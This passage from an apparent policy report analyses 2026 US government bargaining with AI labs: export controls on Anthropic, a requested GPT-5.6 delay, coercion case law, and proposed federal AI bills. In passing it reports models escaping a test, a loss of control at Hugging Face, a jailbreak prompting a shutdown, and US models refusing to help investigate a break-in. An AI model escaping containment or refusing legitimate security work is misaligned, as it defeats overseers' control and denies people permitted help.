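- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability;
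- whether a company gets notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal;
- what legal authority supports a change to a model that officials request informally, especially if they mention a possible penalty;
- how officials record such requests so that public-records laws apply to them.

The last two are the most relevant to governing by negotiation, because an answer would have to cover phone calls and meetings as well as formal letters. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

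The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions help China. As evidence, they wrote that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown of Anthropic's models, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American ones refused to help. The share price is weak evidence, since many things move a single stock. The Hugging Face example is more concrete, but the safeguards that made the models refuse legitimate work might have existed without any government pressure. The senators suspected, however, that labs were being too cautious because they couldn't tell what officials wanted.

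Other members raised narrower concerns. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in September for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to coordinate its work on AI safety and cyber defence (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). On 6 October, two Democratic senators asked how much industry had influenced the framework, which was still unpublished (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

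### What Congress could compel

An official can disregard a letter from individual members without breaking any law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2017 that only a committee, or a chair acting for one, can conduct binding oversight. The four House members signed as individual members of Congress. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but the majority party normally decides whether it does. In August, the Center for American Progress called for hearings on the Anthropic controls and the GPT-5.6 delay, and for the next Congress to take up the subject if the current one would not.

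The Export Control Reform Act requires the government to share information it obtained under the export rules with a congressional committee that has jurisdiction, if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks, so the minority party doesn't need the majority's permission. The committee must ordinarily keep confidential business information secret, so this would inform legislators more than the public. The requirement might also leave out what officials wrote among themselves, since it covers information the government "obtained".

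Members could also ask GAO whether the June framework is a rule that the administration should have sent to Congress. GAO has already found that Commerce's informal instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was such a rule. The framework is harder to classify because participation is voluntary. But the Congressional Review Act can cover nonbinding guidance, and a policy for all developers of covered models looks more like a general rule than a letter to Anthropic does. GAO would need to know what the framework contains, so the secrecy could hinder this review too.

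On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that legislators need the text for their own work on AI safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was one of the lead signatories. The coalition accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench their models and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs.

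### Why so few bargains reach a judge

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced two major court rulings, but it was unusual. The company had refused to settle, officials had issued a formal designation, and one of the two statutes they used provides for review in a specified court. Each of the other six cases lacked at least one of these conditions.

A company that has reached a deal usually has little reason to sue. Nvidia wanted licences, Anthropic wanted its models back online, and OpenAI wanted what amounted to permission to launch. Each got most of what it wanted, probably sooner than it would have through a lawsuit, and each would need the same officials' goodwill again. Outsiders such as customers, competitors and researchers often have a stronger motive to sue, but they have to satisfy rules on who may bring a case.

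Plaintiffs must first show standing, which requires a concrete injury that most potential challengers of the chip deal would have struggled to prove. In August 2026 the Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly to presidential instructions on postal ballots. CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) reported that the justices voted six to three to dismiss a suit by several states because the disputed portion "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the executive branch". A challenger to the June order on AI could meet the same objection, because that order instructs agencies and asks developers to volunteer. A security firm would have a better case if it could show that officials had refused it early access to a model and that it lost business as a result. But it might never learn that it had been refused, because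 the list of partners and the selection criteria are secret.

If a plaintiff has standing, officials can withdraw the measure and argue that nothing remains to decide. The Supreme Court made this harder in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had removed a man from its no-fly list during his lawsuit and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Court let the case continue because the declaration didn't show that officials would not do the same thing again. Lutnick's letter of 30 June is arguably worse for the government, since it expressly reserves the right to reimpose controls.

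The controls also ended before Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech could get a ruling, but courts can move quickly. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. If Legion had sued on Monday, 15 June, the first working day after the shutdown, and the court had ruled just as quickly, the ruling would have come on 2 July, two days after Commerce lifted the controls. In a shutdown only slightly longer than Anthropic's, a court could plausibly rule before the shutdown ended.

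Export-control decisions are also exempt from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers. The second argument is now very hard to win because the Supreme Court, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), limited it to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute.

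The 15% deal with Nvidia and AMD comes closest to meeting this test because the statute expressly bans licence fees, but there is no obvious plaintiff to challenge it. A challenge to the Anthropic letter would be much harder, since the statute doesn't specifically forbid treating access to a hosted model as an export.

### When a request becomes an unlawful threat

As far as is known, neither the NSA's request to pause research nor the request to delay GPT-5.6 came with an order. Even without an order, the Constitution limits what officials may do by asking, at least if the request concerns speech.

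The leading early case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to discourage the sale of unsuitable books to young people. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission's practices were unconstitutional censorship, noting that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

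In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to overlook an insurance company's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not use their power over a company to suppress views they dislike. To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court found it helpful to consider the tone of the communication, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

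| | GPT-5.6 request | Anthropic's promises in June | Request to pause cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Altman described a cooperative process | Formal letters, the first with a warning of penalties | Not public |
| Power over the company | Commerce could have tried export controls | Commerce had just used them | The NSA decides which models fall under the June order |
| How the company took it | As the quickest way to a wide release, OpenAI said | Anthropic repaired the model and made promises | The labs restricted access to their findings; what they thought of the request is unclear |
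| Adverse consequences | None reported | Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls | None reported |
| Connection with speech | Disputed | Disputed | Strong for publication and probably for research |

Anthropic would have the best evidence of a threat, because Lutnick linked future controls, in writing, to the company's promises. It would have more trouble showing that the threat was aimed at speech. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but they have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if a model's output is speech, the government could argue that it was regulating a dangerous capability, not an opinion.

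The cryptographers would probably find it easier to show that the pause affected speech, since mathematicians communicate by publishing results. They would have difficulty proving coercion. A lab might pause its research because it agrees that the work is dangerous, so a court would need some evidence that the lab had been afraid of the NSA. Emails and notes from the talks could provide that evidence, but a plaintiff usually wouldn't see them until the lawsuit was past its early stages.

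An outsider may be able to sue even when the company goes along with a request. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers won even though their distributor had given in. A similar challenge failed in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts, but the Supreme Court found that they lacked standing because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content. A customer denied GPT-5.6 would have clearer evidence that the government caused the denial. The Center for American Progress noted that Altman had announced a limited preview, at the government's request, "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The customer would still have to show that losing early access to a model infringed its freedom of speech, which seems difficult.

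A plaintiff who wins may also get less than expected. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, an appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A court can still order officials to stop despite this kind of immunity, but such an order is of limited use to a lab whose 13-day delay is already over.

### Favouritism and retaliation

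The weakness of these checks matters more because critics don't trust officials to treat companies fairly. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) accused the administration of using its regulatory power to pit companies against one another for favourable treatment, and of retaliating against AI companies for limiting how their technology is used. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

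The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic are the best-documented case of alleged retaliation, though the two courts that reviewed them disagreed about the motive.

There is much less evidence that the June export controls were retaliatory. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and officials soon delayed a release by OpenAI too.

Claims of favouritism are harder to judge. Agencies often consult the firms they know best, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were obvious companies to ask about the draft framework. But it was unfair not to give their competitors an equivalent opportunity. Nvidia met with Trump and two cabinet members shortly before the reported exemption for open models, and that timing is a reason to ask for records of what they discussed.

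The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical case in which a president delays one company's model but approves one from a competitor that he or his family has invested in. Nobody has documented a real case.

The administration's general answer has been that companies join the review voluntarily and decide for themselves when to release a model. This doesn't fully answer a charge of favouritism, since a voluntary programme can still treat some members better than others. Officials could answer it more convincingly by publishing, without naming customers, how many organisations each lab proposed, how many of those the government approved, and how long each lab waited.

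## Legislation and rule-making as the alternative

More openness would make individual bargains fairer, but it wouldn't settle whether officials should be making them. Legal scholars disagreed about this long before frontier models existed. Some think a bargain can be better than a rule, and much of the argument is about when that is the case.

### When bargaining works

During the 2008 financial crisis, U.S. officials dealt with failing companies one at a time, for example by arranging the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan. The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring called this "regulation by deal". In their abstract, reprinted in the law blog post *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, they describe officials who stretched their statutory authority without quite breaking the law and cared more about finishing the next deal than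 about consistency.

Davidoff Solomon and Zaring returned to the subject in *The Dealmaking State* (2016), after Trump first won the presidency. They argue that deals suit a financial crisis because speed matters most then and courts are reluctant to interfere. They cite an estimate that the government paid out $623 billion in bailouts and got back $698 billion, but caution that this may not be a profit after accounting for the risk of losing the money. Haste also had drawbacks, as the government kept renegotiating its rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and shareholders sued over the later terms.

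Outside a crisis, they would accept government by deal only on four conditions:

- the government publishes the contracts;
- it takes its time over them;
- a statute gives it reasonable authority to act this way;
- companies in similar positions get similar treatment.

The AI cases mostly fail these tests. The 15% chip deal and the June framework have no public text. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic a day after Amazon's warning, and Commerce's authority to send it was doubtful. Nvidia and AMD got equal terms, but officials treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 quite differently. The January 2026 chip measures come closest to passing, because officials had turned the bargain into published rules by then.

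A model able to break into most software could fairly be called a crisis in early April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Commerce wrote to Anthropic 66 days after that announcement, whereas a bank can collapse over a weekend, so officials had time to publish at least a rough standard. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring also expect ordinary procedure to return as the urgency fades, but the June framework has no known end date.

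Wu (2011) argues in *Agency Threats* that informal threats from agencies suit an industry that is changing rapidly and where the facts are unclear, even without an emergency. A rule written too early may fix a bad guess in law for years, while doing nothing gives up public oversight at a critical time. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in settled industries. AI seems to be almost exactly the kind of fast-changing industry Wu had in mind.

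Wu's best-known example is less like the AI cases because it was public. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' right to use the applications they chose. Any provider could read the speech and adjust. Wu also defends private letters and meetings, but when officials phone one lab with a demand, other labs learn little about what the officials want.

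Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, rejects Wu's argument as a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and later drop it, and the law allows emergency rules. Brito also describes what followed Powell's speech. The FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 without conceding that the agency had any authority to act. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC lacked jurisdiction over a larger provider's internet service, so Madison River may have paid for breaking a rule that the FCC had no power to make.

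Brito's objection about knowledge applies well to AI. If officials don't know enough to write a standard for safeguards, it's hard to see how they know that one company's safeguards fall short. The best answer to this objection is that a mistaken demand is easier to undo than a mistaken rule. Fable 5 was back online in 18 days, while the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS had disowned it.

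Lars Noah, a law professor who has written about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worries more about what agencies can obtain this way. In a passage quoted by Bexis (2008), Noah describes the FDA threatening a sanction, or withholding a benefit, to get "voluntary" compliance with requests it could not impose directly. In *Governance by the Backdoor*, Noah adds that even when an agency could have imposed the same demand formally, doing it informally sacrifices procedural safeguards. Commerce obtained Anthropic's promises about future models in much the same way.

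*Governance by Shakedown* (Pollack, 2026) proposes distinguishing such bargains from ordinary enforcement by comparing the official reason for acting with what officials ask for. By that measure, the 15% chip payment looks worst. Anthropic's new classifier looks fine because it fixed the flaw officials had complained about. The computing power Anthropic offered for joint research is somewhere in between.

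Pollack, who considers the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic a shakedown, thinks the tactic works mainly because of timing. Officials can harm a company in a day, while courts and Congress take months to respond, so the company may give in to a demand that a judge would later have struck down. A statute would therefore help most if it made review happen sooner.

### A published export rule

Commerce could already regulate the export of models by general rule. The Export Control Reform Act provides one route, in the same section that Lutnick cited in the June letter, 50 U.S.C. § 4817:

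1. Commerce and other agencies identify a technology that is essential to national security. They must give the public notice and a chance to comment. They must also consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, whether a control would work, and what it would do to research in the United States.
2. Under subsection (b)(2), Commerce sets the level of control in coordination with the State and Defense departments. It has to consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology.
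3. Commerce normally has to require a licence for countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which include China. It can leave other countries alone.

This process would have addressed two weaknesses of the June letter. Commerce could have required licences for China and Russia without cutting off a hospital in Britain. It would also have had to consider how far Chinese models could already do the same things.

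The drawback of rule-making is that it is slow. BIS asked for comments on controlling 14 categories of emerging technology, including AI, in November 2018, and first controlled model weights more than six years later, in the Diffusion Rule.

The second route is much faster. BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it has not yet classified but wants to control because they give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. With the agreement of the State and Defense departments, BIS can add an item by publishing a rule that takes effect at once. The control lasts a year unless BIS extends it, and exporters need a licence to export the item to any country except Canada. In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that helps train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and took comments afterwards.

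A 0Y521 rule in June would have been almost as disruptive as the letter, because Anthropic would still have needed to know where its users were from. (Legion LegalTech's Canadian developers might have kept their access.) But the rule would have applied to any lab with a comparable model, and it would have had a default end date.

Either route requires the government to give up some secrecy, because a rule has to describe what it controls. BIS could reveal less by using a crude measure, as it did in the Diffusion Rule, which applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

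A published rule would not settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export, which is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. A rule also could not set conditions for Americans' use of a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for model releases in general.

### The federal bills

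Members of Congress have proposed several such laws. The table compares three bills with a draft that Anthropic circulated privately. Politico published that draft on 16 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
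| Sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | None known |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | The Energy Department runs the tests | A court, at the government's request |
| Standard | Imminent catastrophic risk | Catastrophic harm | Completion of government testing | Imminent catastrophic risk |
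| When it applies | Development, internal use or release | Mainly after release | Before release | When the government asks a court to block a model |
| Stage | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Unpublished until the leak |

The bills differ on when the government should act. Hawley and Blumenthal would require every developer above a computing threshold to submit its models for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is the most cautious approach and probably the slowest. In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

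Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. It described the trigger as a deployed model causing catastrophic harm, while an account on Rep. Lieu's website (2026) referred to systems that *could* cause it. Under the first description, the power would have been useless against Fable 5 because it would begin only after the harm had occurred.

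Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before taking a model offline. That requirement probably would have kept Commerce from taking Fable 5 offline over Amazon's report, a step Anthropic considers a mistake. It would also delay officials in a real emergency, even if a judge can sometimes act within a day. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule. Safety advocates called its draft weaker than the main bill in Congress, partly because it would not require outside evaluators to be licensed.

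Senate negotiators have been working on another draft, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed in June

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposes the most detailed procedure. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on larger companies. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed independent evaluator that could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

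The secretary could then restrict the model by emergency order. The order differs from the June letter in most respects except who signs it.

| | Letter of 12 June 2026 | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary |
| Standard | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
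| Warning | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Way back | At Commerce's discretion | The order must state the conditions for lifting it |
| Hearing | None | Decision within 30 days of a request, with the burden of proof on Commerce |
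| Court review | Very narrow | Ordinary review, but usually only of final orders |
| Publication | None required | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions; Congress gets every order within three days |

If Lutnick had served a provisional order on 12 June, Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing. If Anthropic had asked on the last day, Commerce could have taken until 22 July to decide. The provisional order would have lapsed on 27 July unless Commerce had replaced it with a final one, which could have lasted until 25 October without renewal.

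Anthropic got its models back on 1 July by negotiating, so the statutory procedure could have been slower. With one exception, the bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order follows. An 18-day shutdown that Commerce then lifted might never reach a judge, as Legion LegalTech's case didn't. Pollack thought quick restraining orders had protected law firms and universities from similar pressure, and the bill would largely remove that protection for the first 45 days.

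The higher standard would probably have helped Anthropic more than the hearing. Commerce would have needed to link Amazon's jailbreak to a possible disaster, not just to the risk of foreign spies using the model. But Anthropic's best evidence might have counted for less than expected. The bill excludes information that is publicly available from other sources, but other foundation models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi, don't count as sources. Anthropic could still argue that help from a public chatbot is "publicly available" under a different clause.

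The bill could also allow another letter like the one in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick cited a different ground, diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same. The clause also wouldn't stop informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

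The bill covers models that a company uses only internally, which the June executive order largely misses. A loss of control such as the one at Hugging Face would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, noted that developers would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal. It also pointed out that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on very large risks.

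### Laws that already apply to the labs

The same developers already have duties under state and European law. The main EU duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
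|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model | Publish a safety framework; disclose information to a new state office | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and document this for regulators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
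| Approval before release | No | No | No |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws apply to every developer above the threshold, and a lab can read them before it trains a model. They would have done little about the dispute over Fable 5, because a jailbreak that has harmed nobody is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, and California could not have ordered the model offline.

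*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the state checks their claims. This seems a sensible answer to Wu's worry about writing rules too early, because the law commits the state to few assumptions about what safe development looks like. But a company may be able to comply with a modest plan.

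There is little evidence so far about enforcement. Ziosi and colleagues were still discussing basic choices in November, such as which companies the policy should cover and how to sort incident reports. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. The RAISE Act has no enforcement record and may never have a long one, because the FRONTIER Act would override much of it, along with SB 53 and a similar law in Illinois. In the meantime, the December 2025 order directs federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

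### Speed and knowledge

Governing by statute is not necessarily faster than negotiating with developers. California took about four months to sue OpenAI over the July break-in. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first regulations would be due 180 days after enactment, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. By then the labs would probably have replaced their current models. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI even after Congress has granted the power to regulate it.

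A statute can let an official act quickly and require an explanation afterwards. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could come as fast as the June letter, since it doesn't need a technical assessment first. Writing general standards takes longer, and officials who bargain case by case avoid that delay mostly because they don't write such standards.

Legislators may not know more than negotiators. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a lab train a dangerous model with less computation, the bill might not cover it, while an official could still call the lab. Private evaluators might know more than CAISI's small staff, but the company under assessment would choose its own evaluator, and the bill requires annual reports on whether evaluators are independent of the industry.

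### Who wants a statute

The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws but has kept its own review of models voluntary, at least on paper. OpenAI has asked for a repeatable process and more money for CAISI. Anthropic goes further and accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to its statement on the June shutdown, which the Cato Institute quoted.

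Critics on the right agree that officials have too much discretion but disagree on the remedy. Cato wants Congress to pass a framework for AI. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, prefers voluntary testing by CAISI because legal checkpoints tend to expand. Loesel cites China, which first had companies register their algorithms and later withheld approval until officials were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. This is a fair warning about licensing but a weaker argument against a law that limits what officials may do. Voluntary testing also did not prevent the events of June, which came after labs had been volunteering for CAISI's tests for almost two years.

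On the left, the Center for American Progress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It wants those checks to apply whichever legal authority officials use, which would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with legislation to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

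Much of the remaining disagreement is about what states would lose. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an earlier proposal by Obernolte and Trahan, which a safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Companies probably find a federal bill attractive because it would override state laws, but a weak federal law could then leave the public with less protection than it has now.

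LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Any of the bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
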